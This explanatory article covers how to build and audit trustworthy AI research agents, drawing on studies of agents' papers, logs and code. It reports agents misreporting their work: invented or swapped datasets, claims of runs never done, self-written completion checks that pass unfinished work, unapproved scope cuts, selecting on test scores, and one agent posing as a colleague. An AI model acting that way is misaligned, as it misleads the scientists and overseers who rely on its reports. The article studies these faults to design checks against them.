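# Building and checking trustworthy AI agents for scientific research

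## What makes a research agent trustworthy

A research agent is an AI system, built on a large language model, that chooses and carries out steps of a research project with tools such as search engines, program code and laboratory instruments. Choosing its own steps distinguishes it from a chatbot. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as a research agent only if the system, rather than a person, selects the next action within at least one stage of the work. Some agents cover a single stage, such as proposing hypotheses, and others take a project from idea to manuscript.

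Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes several research agents: The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI; Robin and Kosmos, from the San Francisco laboratory FutureHouse; and Carl, from the Autoscience Institute. Carl wrote four papers with varying amounts of human help, and reviewers for an AI conference, who did not know Carl was an AI system, accepted three of them. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey, divides research agents' work into literature search, hypothesis and planning, experiment, validation, and reporting. It rates current systems as strong at searching, drafting, coding and some bounded experiments, but much weaker at validating results and rejecting poor directions. A scientist can therefore easily get a finished manuscript with little idea whether to believe it.

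### One project, from question to draft

Suppose a cell-biology laboratory asks an agent whether removing mislabeled photographs from a training set makes an image classifier more accurate. (The project is invented for illustration.)

The agent first narrows the question by picking a public dataset, a baseline classifier and a measure of accuracy, which the eventual paper presents as the design of the study. A reader of that paper cannot see the laboratory's instructions or the two other datasets the agent considered and dropped. In the literature search, the agent runs thirty queries, retrieves sixty papers, reads only the abstracts of most and cites twelve. The reader sees the twelve cited papers, but not the queries or the paper with a contrary result that the agent passed over.

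Then the agent writes code. Its loading script fails twice, and the third version runs but lets some of the test photographs into the training set, which inflates the score. The paper has one sentence on data preparation. Overnight the agent tries forty settings of the classifier. Nine crash, and the paper reports the best of the other thirty-one. During the analysis the agent drops one run as an outlier and switches to a different accuracy measure after seeing the results under both. The reader gets a table and can't tell which choices the agent made before seeing the results.

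Drafting loses more detail, for example when "better in three runs out of five" becomes "consistently better". *Scaling Science* (2026) describes research papers as compressed narratives optimized to persuade human readers, and warns that retrieving text is not the same as having evidence one can compute with.

Real systems have failed in similar ways. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues tested two research agents. According to Undark, both seemed at times to make up a dataset, analyze it, and name the original dataset in the report instead. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) cites the same study and adds that readers could easily overlook the faults in the finished paper, and that finding them required the logs and the code.

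A few terms help describe what the reader has lost. A *claim* is a single checkable statement in the agent's report, such as "accuracy rose by two points". An *artifact* is any stored product of the project, whether a dataset, program, result file, figure or draft. The *trace* is everything recorded during a run: prompts, responses, tool calls, code, outputs and intermediate files. A *decision log* records, in time order, what the people and agents on a project proposed, chose, approved, rejected or changed, and names who was responsible for each entry. *Provenance* is the record of what an artifact came from, what process produced it and who handled it. An *explanation* is a statement of why the agent made a choice. In the photograph project, the trace would hold all forty settings and the decision log would show the late change of measure. Provenance would connect the two-point claim to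 a result file, and that file to the leaking script.

### Grounds for relying on a result

*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) treats trustworthiness as a relation between a user and an output. On this account, a system is trustworthy when it gives a particular user adequate grounds to rely on the output, verify it, contest it or leave it alone. This differs from "trust" as people often use the word, for a state of mind that a confident tone can produce without any evidence. A scientist may accept a correct result because she examined the data or because the prose sounded sure, and a study that counts only correct acceptances will not distinguish the two cases. Including citations and explanations is not enough, since the user must still be able to find out whether the cited source supports the specific claim. The framework is philosophical,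 takes its cases from law, medicine and hiring, and does not provide a way to measure trustworthiness.

In fault-tolerant computing, a system is dependable if its service can justifiably be trusted under stated conditions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to language-model agents. Whether an agent meets it depends heavily on the conditions stated. *Symposium* (Pratt, 2026) adds that trust is a judgment for a particular purpose, since the same evidence may justify a cheap follow-up experiment but fall well short of justifying a clinical recommendation.

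A capable agent is not necessarily a trustworthy one. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, asks developers to report a system's autonomy separately from its capability and its reliability, because a machine working on a question fixed in advance may make an important discovery while a far more independent one produces trivial or incorrect work. Even a system that runs can be hard to check. Among 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the execution traces or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance choices) that a reviewer needs to reproduce a run.

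Mo accepts that human scientists cannot fully explain their reasoning either, and that science manages anyway. Philosophers have long separated how a scientist arrives at an idea from how the scientist justifies it, and an idea can come from a dream or an accident. When neural networks suggested conjectures in knot theory, mathematicians proved theorems based on those conjectures, so the networks' opacity no longer mattered. Where no proof is available, Mo argues, scientists rely on social checks. Colleagues can question an author, and an author who misleads them loses reputation or a career. An agent faces no such loss, so a visible record of its work has to stand in for those checks.

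A record is an imperfect substitute because it does not restrain an agent the way the prospect of disgrace restrains a person. It only allows someone else to catch the fault, if they look. Mo also requires a named human to answer for each AI contribution, which at least gives someone a reason to look.

### Five design aims

A builder can work toward these grounds for trust by pursuing five aims, each of which supports a different kind of check: reliability, provenance, explainable reasoning, control of hallucination and bias, and auditable logs.

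Reliability means the agent does its work correctly and consistently within stated limits. Repeated runs can show that a finding was not a fluke, but they cannot expose a mistake that recurs every time. For example, the leaking script in the photograph project would inflate the accuracy on every rerun.

Provenance lets a reader trace a number back through the result file and the program to the data. This is enough to reveal that the data were invented or that a figure came from an outdated file, but judging whether the data measured the right thing takes knowledge of the field.

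An auditable log shows what happened and in what order, as long as nobody can quietly edit it afterward. Pratt's Symposium, a framework for groups of scientists who use many agents, makes every published entry permanent, so a correction has to be a new entry. Pratt compares this to scientific publishing, which lets readers judge how far to trust a claim without certifying that it is true.

An agent's explanation of why it made a decision is most useful when someone can test it. If the agent reports that it dropped a run because of a corrupted file, a colleague can open the file. But the model may make up a plausible reason that had no part in the decision. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what produced the decision, though even a perfectly faithful explanation may describe a bad reason.

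A *hallucination* is a claim that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the sources or data. *Bias* here is a systematic lean in what the agent searches for, tests or reports, such as publishing only the best of thirty-one results. Controls such as checking every citation against its source, or committing to an accuracy measure before the experiment, reduce both problems but don't eliminate either, and a claim that matches its source is still false if the source is wrong.

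So none of the five proves that a claim is true. The strongest support comes from a *verifier*, a check outside the model's own judgment, such as a proof checker, a measurement or an independent rerun. Ding and colleagues find the clearest successes where a verifier decides which results count. In FunSearch, for example, a language model proposes programs and an automatic evaluator runs and scores them, and the combination has produced new mathematics. Few fields have such a clear test. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, made dozens of inorganic compounds, but later scrutiny of how it had identified them showed that a physical experiment is only as reliable as its measurements.

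### The Robot Scientists

Machines were documenting their own research before language models existed. Ross King's group at Aberystwyth University built Adam, a robotic laboratory, to find out which yeast genes encode certain enzymes. Adam went into service at the end of 2005. It drew hypotheses from a logical model of yeast metabolism and from gene databases, designed growth experiments, ran them with robot arms and incubators, and analyzed the growth curves. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) reports that Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses. Manual experiments verified three of the 12, and a literature search found evidence for six more.

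Each of Adam's hypotheses was a line of formal logic stating that a given gene encodes a given enzyme, both identified by catalog codes. From each hypothesis, Adam derived a testable prediction that a yeast strain without the gene would grow differently when its medium contained a particular compound. *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research* (King, Liakata and colleagues, 2011) describes the resulting record, which arranges 9,312 units of research in a tree ten levels deep. The tree starts with the whole investigation and narrows to one enzyme, one gene, one added compound and eventually a single replicate with more than 300 observations. The paper compares the record to the trace of a computer program. Adam produced it as a by-product of its work, whereas human scientists have to be persuaded to record their research in this detail.

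Adam also shows that a good record does not prevent wrong conclusions. From assays with 11 compounds, it concluded that the gene YIL033C encodes a glutaminase. But the gene encodes part of a protein kinase that helps regulate metabolism, and this regulatory role could produce the same growth pattern. Adam's model of yeast could not represent control by kinases, so Adam never considered this explanation. Sparkes and colleagues count the conclusion as incorrect, though they leave open that the gene may have both functions. The error came from the model rather than from a gap in the log, and because the model was explicit, the group could identify exactly what was missing.

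Eve, the group's second robot, screened compounds for possible drugs. *Genesis* (2024), on a successor system, describes Eve's most significant discovery as the finding that triclosan, a common toothpaste ingredient, blocks an enzyme in malaria parasites, including drug-resistant forms of the enzyme. Eve searched for good compounds more than it compared competing explanations, and in 2010 a formal record of its work was still only planned. Ding and colleagues considered the claims of this lineage auditable by construction, a description that fits Adam best.

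Adam's hypotheses were clear partly because they all had to fit a vocabulary chosen in advance. Language-model agents work in open prose and arbitrary code, and designers disagree about how much of Adam's formal structure to restore. King prefers formal languages and wants every claim to carry a machine-readable record of its evidence, the analyses applied and the remaining uncertainty. Pratt instead requires agents to fill in certain fields, mostly in free text. He argues that capable agents can read informal content and that a fixed vocabulary would exclude too much science, but concedes that nothing guarantees an agent will fill in a field as intended. The dispute is still open, since King's proposal is a roadmap and Pratt illustrates his with a synthetic record.

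### How errors pass from step to step

A research project has more to check than a chatbot's answer to one question, because the output of each step becomes the input of the next, and a later step can handle a false statement correctly. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three open-source "deep research" systems, which search the web and write reports with citations. In such a system, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. The study compared sentences with the inputs of the agent that wrote them, then traced faulty sentences in the final report back to their origin. In one chain, the searcher made up a claim, and the researcher and the orchestrator passed it on faithfully. Comparing the report with the notes the orchestrator received would not have revealed the error.

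Inherited errors were a minority of the faults in final reports. In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, 84.7% of the faults arose at the orchestrator, mostly through missing or incomplete citations, and about 15% came from earlier agents. In MS-Agent, nearly half came from the agent that writes the chapters. The inherited share may be higher than these figures suggest, because the tracing runs backward and stops at the first fault. If a sentence rests on an invented fact and then loses its citation, it counts only against the orchestrator. The figures come from 20 research questions and a language-model judge, which agreed exactly with human annotators on 76% of 50 test sentences.

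A claim can also change as it passes between agents. According to *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), later agents may preserve, soften, correct or amplify an early falsehood, and a score for the final answer cannot show which of these happened.

A fault can occur long before its symptom appears. Wang and colleagues analyzed 95 failed runs of systems of cooperating agents. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before the failure became visible was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. *PIVOT* (2026) also reports that the most common failure is ignoring available information rather than lacking it.

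In one run from the same study, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some files were. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The study covered general office and web tasks, a language model annotated the runs, and a sample of failures cannot show how often agents fail. These failures do show why checking only the last step is too late. Restarting from a saved state would often fail too, because in 56 of the 95 runs the restart would have repeated the faulty plan or policy.

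An agent can also take a different path each time it runs, because its outputs depend partly on chance and on small details of the prompt, and a provider may change the model without changing its name. A second run may reach the same answer by another route, so a reviewer needs the traces of both runs to judge whether the second confirms the first. Small error rates at each step also add up over a long run.

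The volume of an agent's work also matters. Pratt estimates that an agent can plausibly generate and test dozens or hundreds of hypotheses in a day. Adam was no slower. *Representation of research hypotheses* reports that it could start about 1,000 experiments and make more than 200,000 observations daily. But Adam's experiments shared one format, and a short query could pull out every test of a given strain in a given medium. A language-model agent may instead write a differently structured script for each hypothesis.

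Mo projects that the gap between what agents produce and what people can verify could grow between 250-fold and 30,000-fold in five years. The calculation assumes that longer tasks mean more output and that human checking capacity stays constant, and either assumption could be wrong. Her proposal, which does not depend on the projection, is to run automated checks on everything, have people inspect random samples and flagged items, and fully review high-stakes claims. Random samples can easily miss a single bad decision near the start of a project, where Wang and colleagues found most faults. The choices of dataset and accuracy measure should therefore get full review, even if they seem routine at the time.

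## How research agents misreport their work

The safeguards in a research agent should match the ways agents go wrong, and the best evidence of these failures comes from comparing finished papers with the code and logs behind them. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) makes this comparison for 135 papers by nine agents. None of the papers met every condition set by the scientists behind the problems, and 114 failed on integrity.

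### Fifteen open problems

Ten scientists, most with current or past ties to US Department of Energy national laboratories, proposed follow-up problems to 15 of their own papers. The problems come from quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry, materials science and scientific machine learning, and an agent can work on all of them using only code. Some have a numerical target, such as reconstructing test functions from fewer measurements than existing methods need. About half are exploratory. In one of these, the agent must find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails, so it must first decide what experiment would answer the question.

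None of these problems had a published answer to grade against, so each scientist stated what a successful follow-up would have to show. Claude Opus 5, an AI model from Anthropic, turned those statements into a detailed specification and two grading rubrics, and the scientists then made 112 edits. A submission passes on *integrity* if it contains no fabrication or unverifiable claims. It passes on *completeness* if the paper, code and logs include everything the specification asks for, and on *sufficiency* if the work meets the scientist's standard for success.

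The integrity rules are specific to each problem. One task is to extend a simulation of plasma waves on a quantum chip to include nonlinear effects. An agent could make the computation much easier by simulating only states with a single excitation, but that would remove the nonlinearity the project is meant to study. The rules require logs showing that the simulation covered the full range of states. They also require the agent to write down its model and error tolerance before the validation runs, and to report every setting it planned to test. The specification stated these rules, so the agents knew them before they started.

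The agents also had generous resources. Each received the original paper with its code and data, could search the internet, and had no time limit. For six of the problems, each agent had a machine with eight high-end graphics processors. When an agent stopped, Lee and colleagues restarted it and told it to assess its own work, up to five times or until it judged the submission complete.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra graded every submission four times, and a rubric item passed only if at least three of the four gradings passed it. To meet a condition, a submission had to pass every item under it. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine agents tested, and it ranked first.

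### What the nine agents got wrong

The table below shows the results by agent. The last two columns give the share of individual rubric items each agent passed. "Scientific items" cover both completeness and sufficiency.

| Agent | Papers passing all integrity items (of 15) | Papers passing at least 90% of them (of 15) | Integrity items passed | Scientific items passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 97.8% | 83.6% |
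| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 65.3% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 64.7% | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 57.4% | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 54.4% | 44.3% |

Only one of the 135 submissions, from GPT-6 Astra, was complete. It also passed on integrity, but no submission met the scientist's bar. The most common problem was poor records, with 128 submissions lacking adequate versions of required files, such as a timestamped plan or a training log for each run. In 83 submissions, the work missed the scientific targets.

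The most common integrity failure was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which the judge found in 90 submissions. In 85 submissions, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence. Such a number may be invented or may be a real value from the wrong run, and these problems need different fixes. In 68 submissions, the paper claimed work that the agent had never done. Less often, agents used held-out data during development (23), drew misleading comparisons or conclusions (21), or misreported the results of the method they were comparing against (15). In only two submissions did agents type results directly into the code and present them as computed. A submission could have more than one of these faults.

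Requiring a paper to pass every item can make agents look worse than they are, but the effect here is small. If 90% of the items were enough, only ten of the 114 failed papers would pass, and six agents would still have no passing paper. A more serious problem is that the integrity rubric covers traceability as well as honesty. A paper may fail because the agent did not date its plan properly, which makes the result impossible to trust but does not make it false. The 68 papers that falsely claim completed work are clearer evidence of misreporting. The agents also cannot be compared with human researchers, because no human has yet done these follow-ups and had them scored with the same rubric.

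The choice of judge matters most for the ranking. A model may be lenient toward work that resembles its own, so GPT-6 Astra's 11 passes deserve more caution than the other scores. The finding that no submission met all three conditions is more reliable, because any such favoritism would have helped at least one agent pass.

Lee and colleagues compared the judge with human experts. Each original paper's author read three follow-ups by different agents, without knowing which agent had written each one. The judge agreed with all 41 of the experts' criticisms about whether a follow-up had met its goal. It agreed with about 80% of their criticisms of general weaknesses that the rubrics covered, and with fewer on scientific quality. However, the comparison started from the experts' criticisms, so it could reveal faults the judge missed but not faults it wrongly reported. None of the questions was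 specifically about integrity.

### How agents pass their own work

Every agent had several chances to review its submission, so Lee and colleagues investigated why those reviews had so little effect. They examined the traces of 64 runs for three kinds of behavior chosen in advance. Claude Opus 5 proposed the labels, and three of the researchers checked each one. The researchers agreed immediately on 156 of the 192 labels and settled the rest by discussion.

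In 58 of the 64 runs, the agent treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 34 runs, it recognized a shortfall but wrote it up as a limitation instead of trying to fix it. In 21 runs, it reduced the work without permission, for example by running fewer experiments than the specification required.

Two cases show how a check can pass while work is missing. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two sizes each, but its launching script included them at only one size. The agent then wrote a completion checker that took its list of expected runs from that script, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete although the agent had never scheduled four of the planned ones. In another project, Claude Opus 4.8 had to test a quantum method on four benchmarks under two hardware layouts. Its script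 listed all eight combinations but checked for results under only one layout, and the agent marked the whole requirement as passed. Although the specification asked for the runs, the agent had replaced two of the missing ones with an argument, which may well be right, that their results would match those of other runs.

Agents also spent much of their checking effort on the document itself. In a chemistry project, Claude Opus 4.8 announced that it had verified the full paper "end to end", but its scripts searched for compilation errors, broken references and leftover placeholders. It didn't notice until about 500 steps later that a table listed only 17 of the 27 features its method used.

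All six runs without lenient self-checking came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The published list of cases covers seven agents and leaves out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the two with the highest item scores, so these proportions may not hold for them. Letting an agent work longer is unlikely to fix the problem, since longer runs did not pass more items when Lee and colleagues compared papers by the same agent.

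The case of the 41 runs is the most instructive for builders. The checker worked as written, but it had the same omission it should have caught. A useful completion check has to start from the plan that a person approved, and the agent that ran the experiments should not write the check.

### Controlled tests of two AI scientists

*Into the Unknown* shows which faults turn up in ambitious projects, but such projects differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of any one fault. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), the Carnegie Mellon study mentioned earlier in connection with invented datasets, took the opposite approach. It tested Agent Laboratory, which can assist researchers or work alone, and the second version of Sakana's AI Scientist.

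The three researchers invented a task that could not have appeared in either system's training data. Each example is a string of colored shapes, labeled "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule such as "exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol". The system has to build a classifier that predicts the label. Because the researchers controlled the rules, the data and the difficulty, they could set up a separate test for each suspected fault.

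**Choosing easy datasets.** Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets that varied in difficulty. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets, but it took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist spread its choices fairly evenly until the list also showed the best known score for each dataset. The share of its choices from the easiest fifth then rose from 18% to 47%.

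**Training on the test data.** To detect a leak like the one in the photograph project, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A classifier that had learned the hidden rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would be suspicious. Neither system had trained on the test set. But in two of 20 runs, Agent Laboratory used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and its papers did not say so. The AI Scientist did the same in five of 20 runs and sometimes failed to disclose it. Three of those five runs reported 100% accuracy.

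**Picking a flattering measure.** The systems could report two equally valid versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to strings with many different shapes and the other to strings with many different colors. Luo and colleagues corrupted the test labels to lower one version, so a system choosing the flattering number would report the other. Agent Laboratory's choice instead depended mostly on the order of the instructions. When the shape measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, and when the color measure came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist often reported both but in many runs substituted measures of its own. The researchers found no evidence of deliberate misuse, though an arbitrary choice can mislead a reader just as much.

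**Reporting the best of several attempts.** Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist both score their own candidate experiments and carry the best one forward. Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidates and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results now had the worst test result. This should not have affected the selection, because test scores are supposed to play no part in it. But Agent Laboratory went from choosing the candidate with the best training and validation results in 78.5% of trials to choosing it in 43.5%. The AI Scientist went from 82% to 31.5%, and the share of trials in which it chose the candidate with the worst training and validation results, which now had the best test score, rose from zero to 49%.

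This last fault comes from the systems' design. In both, the component that picks the winner has access to the test results, so it will keep selecting on them however carefully the model writes. A builder can remove the fault by withholding the test scores until the agent has made its final choice.

The study supports a more restrained account of misconduct than one news report gives. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, relaying a report in *Science* on a conference talk by Shah, says that the agents fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected. The study itself documents undisclosed changes to data, and in one case the reason recorded in the log was faster training or prototyping. Luo and colleagues attribute the AI Scientist's changes to internal feedback that appears to favor quick routes to a high score. Whatever the reason, readers of the agent's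 paper get a false account of the experiment. Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, told *Science* that the findings were worth taking seriously and that such systems already carry warnings about the need for human oversight.

### Finding the faults with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues then measured how much easier these faults are to find when the logs and code are available. For each of the four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify whether the fault was present. In one condition they gave the model only the paper, and in the other they also gave it the logs and code.

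With the paper alone, the model was right 51% of the time, about the same as a coin toss. With the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%. The gain was largest for training on test data, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%. It was smaller for selective reporting, where the model missed a third of the faulty projects even with full records.

These figures support keeping the records, but not leaving the audit to a model. Even with the records, the model raised a false alarm on 30% of sound projects. If ten projects in a hundred had a given fault, a model with these average rates would catch about eight of them and wrongly flag 27 of the other 90. The test may also have been easier than real auditing, because the model was told which fault to look for. Where natural examples were scarce, the researchers planted the fault in the code and altered the logs to match. The study did not measure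 separately how much the logs and the code helped.

The systems in this study are now old, and fabrication by agents was already a known problem at the time. In MLR-Bench, a 2025 test built on 201 topics from machine-learning workshops, agents proposed their own ideas and language models reviewed the resulting papers. Lee and colleagues cite its finding that around 80% of the tasks given to coding agents ended in fabricated or invalid results. The newest agents in *Into the Unknown* do better on integrity than their predecessors, but papers that did not match their evidence were still common in 2026.

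### Two projects without reward hacking

A careful study by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found evidence to the contrary. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked an author of each paper to review the agents' work. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing time.

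The reviewers rejected both papers. But the researchers read the agents' model calls and all of their code and found no significant *reward hacking* (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the work). The agents dropped their original, more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. In the persona project, the agent had planned to show that trained traits would carry over to new behavior, but it dropped this main claim after an early test found no effect. It later ran a fair comparison with a rival method, which overturned the claim that replaced it too. In the other project, a replication briefly seemed to turn a negative result into a positive one, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

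This seems to conflict with *Into the Unknown*, where the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, failed on integrity in all 15 of its papers. All 15 had a mismatch between paper and code, and nine reported work the agent had not done.

Much of the difference comes from the definition. Kirgis and colleagues looked for experiments or data that an agent had hidden or misrepresented to support a more compelling conclusion. A careless mismatch that does not make the results look better falls outside that definition, but it fails the rubric in *Into the Unknown*. Some of Kirgis's collaborators thought that settling too early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking, and the reviewers' comments partly support them. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute wrote that the persona results seemed "clearly a result of post hoc choices". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected that the other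 agent had tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no useful signal existed. Neither agent oversold a success, but the second claimed a more general failure than its experiments could show.

The tasks also differed in what an agent could misreport. In *Into the Unknown*, an agent had to satisfy a long list of required runs, files and numerical targets, and it could misstate any of them. Kirgis and colleagues posed an open question that a negative result could answer. Their agents still broke explicit instructions about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how many pages to write, but the researchers classed this as a failure to follow instructions. For example, the persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

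Supervision also differed, though less than one might expect. Kirgis and colleagues fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but they did not correct the science. The agents got criticism from a separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, and from three outside reviewing tools. The separate reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which made the paper dull but probably more honest. The agents in *Into the Unknown* mostly judged their own work.

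Finally, people read two projects closely in one study, while a model applied a strict checklist to 135 in the other. The readers may have missed small mismatches that a checklist would catch, and the model may have flagged some that a reader would excuse. Two projects are too few to show that deliberate misrepresentation is rare, but both studies are consistent with agents that seldom try to deceive but very often report their work inaccurately. Builders should therefore choose checks that work whatever the cause of the error, such as comparing each number with its source file, rather than rely on finding signs of bad intent in the agent's reasoning.

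### Matching each failure to a record

Most of these failures leave evidence if the system kept the right records. The pairings in the table below are practical inferences from the cases above. Luo and colleagues measured detection for only four kinds of fault, and some of those faults went undetected even with full records. The last failure in the table, like Adam's mistake about the yeast gene, can occur even when the records are accurate.

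| Failure | Record or check that would expose it |
|---|---|
| The paper claims work the agent never did | Compare the approved plan with a list of runs that the computing system, rather than the agent, records |
| A reported number contradicts the evidence | Trace the number to its result file and recompute it |
| The paper describes a different method from the code | Compare the methods section with the exact version of the code that produced the results, then rerun it |
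| The agent substitutes or cuts down a dataset without saying so | Log every data file the program loads, with its origin and number of examples |
| Test data influence development | Keep the test labels out of the agent's reach until the final evaluation, and log every access |
| The paper reports only the best of several attempts | Keep the scores of all runs, including failed ones, and hide test scores from the component that selects the winner |
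| The agent changes or drops a measure | Compare the paper with a plan dated before the first result |
| The agent picks datasets for convenience | Record the candidates and the reason for each choice, then shuffle the list and see whether the choice changes |
| The paper misreports a competing method's results | Rerun the competing method and compare the result with its published score |
| The agent reduces the scope of the work | Require a person's approval in the decision log for any departure from the plan |
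| The agent's own completion check passes unfinished work | Have someone else write the check, starting from the original plan |
| The conclusion goes further than the experiments | Ask an expert to read the claim against the evidence, since the logs may be entirely accurate |

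## Setting requirements that can be tested

A laboratory usually gets such records only if it asks for them before the project starts, and the request must be specific enough that an agent can fail it. "The agent must be transparent" is too vague, because two people can read the same log and disagree about whether the agent meets this requirement. A testable requirement has a measure, a threshold and a test. For example, a laboratory could require that a biologist from outside the project be able to trace at least 95% of a report's claims to their evidence, and test this by giving the biologist several finished reports.

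### What scientists ask for

Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026) describes interviews with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. Ai2, a nonprofit institute that builds AI tools for research, asked them where they would welcome an agent's help, what could go wrong, and what safeguards they would need before trusting an agent with their studies. Many wanted help with large datasets, code, documentation and paperwork. Several check AI-generated answers against the original publications, because they worry about subtle errors that are confidently worded and about tools that retrieve only studies favoring a hypothesis.

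Ai2 grouped these concerns into five dimensions of trust. *Validation* is about checking a result, and *transparency* is about understanding how the agent reached it. *Objectivity* covers bias, and *accountability* covers who verifies the work and stands behind it. *Privacy* covers sensitive data and any files the agent had no permission to open. Privacy can conflict with transparency, because the full trace of a study with human participants may contain their personal data. A laboratory running such a study has to decide in advance who may read which parts of the trace.

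Seventeen interviews can show that a concern exists but not how common it is. Ai2 found its interviewees through a network from its earlier survey work, so they may have thought about AI more than most scientists. The interviews don't supply any thresholds, but Ai2 suggests some tests, which it describes as proposals to develop with scientists. A literature benchmark could check whether an agent overlooks contrary evidence, and a coding benchmark could check whether it opens files outside its authorized scope.

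The table below extends these suggestions to all five dimensions. The thresholds are only illustrations, and each laboratory would have to set its own.

| Dimension | Measure | Example threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Share of reported numbers that someone else can recompute from the stored data | 100% in the abstract, 95% elsewhere | Give the data and code to a colleague who has not seen the results |
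| Privacy | Files the agent opens outside the approved folders | None | Place decoy files beside the real data and read the computer's own access log |
| Objectivity | Share of known contrary studies that the literature review mentions | 90% | Use a question for which experts have already listed the conflicting papers |
| Accountability | Share of changes to the plan that a named person approved beforehand | 100% | Compare the approved plan, the decision log and the runs |
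| Transparency | Average time an outside expert needs to trace a claim to its evidence | Five minutes | Time several experts on a random sample of claims |

### Making the work cheap to check

The time limit in the last row reflects an idea from *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls an agent auditable to a research standard if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to produce the work (E_verify ≪ E_generate). The reviewers may use only the agent's output, the sources it cites and a structured record linking the two. The agent fails if they have to rerun experiments or piece together its reasoning from raw logs.

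An early version of The AI Scientist set out to make neural network training more energy-efficient without losing accuracy. Its new training schedule raised accuracy but used 23% more computation and took 18% longer. The manuscript still claimed improved efficiency, citing accuracy as the main evidence. Independent evaluators spent hours reading code and logs to find the contradiction, and Rasheed and colleagues judged this to be almost as much work as doing the research by hand. The project would have failed a requirement for lower computation at equal accuracy, even though it would have met a vaguer one for "better results".

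A laboratory has to interpret the definition before using it. An agent may write a report in minutes, and nobody can check a report in far less time than that, so the comparison makes sense only if E_generate means the effort a person would need to do the same research. The "≪" sign also doesn't specify a ratio, so the laboratory has to choose one, such as a tenth.

More seriously, some errors, such as the leaking script in the photograph project, are very hard to find without redoing the work. An agent can therefore meet the definition and still be wrong, so a laboratory that cares about the result should also have someone repeat the analysis with their own code.

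The structured record is a *provenance graph*, a network of sources, reasoning steps and claims. Each source entry holds an excerpt, its address and the time of retrieval. Each reasoning entry records an inference, its type and the model that made it, and each claim entry records the statement and its place in the report. Labeled links show whether one entry supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for another. Each "supports" link also has a score between 0 and 1 for its strength. A reader can start from a claim and follow the links back to its sources. Rasheed and colleagues designed the graph mainly for claims based on literature, so an agent that runs experiments would also need entries for its data, code and result files.

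They propose four metrics:

| Metric | Formula |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage (PCov) | Claims with a complete path to sources ÷ all claims |
| Provenance soundness (PSnd) | Claim–source pairs with v(c, s) > τ ÷ all claim–source pairs |
| Contradiction transparency (CTran) | Contradictions the report discloses ÷ contradictions among the retrieved sources |
| Audit effort (AEff) | Total minutes experts spend verifying a sample of claims ÷ claims in the sample |

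In the second formula, each pair consists of a claim c and a source s that it cites, and v(c, s) measures how strongly the source supports the claim. A pair counts as sound if this score is above the threshold τ, which depends on the field. In their example, τ is 0.5 and the scores come from a language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. They suggest estimating audit effort by counting the steps and sources in a claim's path, which is quicker than timing experts. This count could badly underestimate the work, since a path with a single source may lead to a long and difficult paper.

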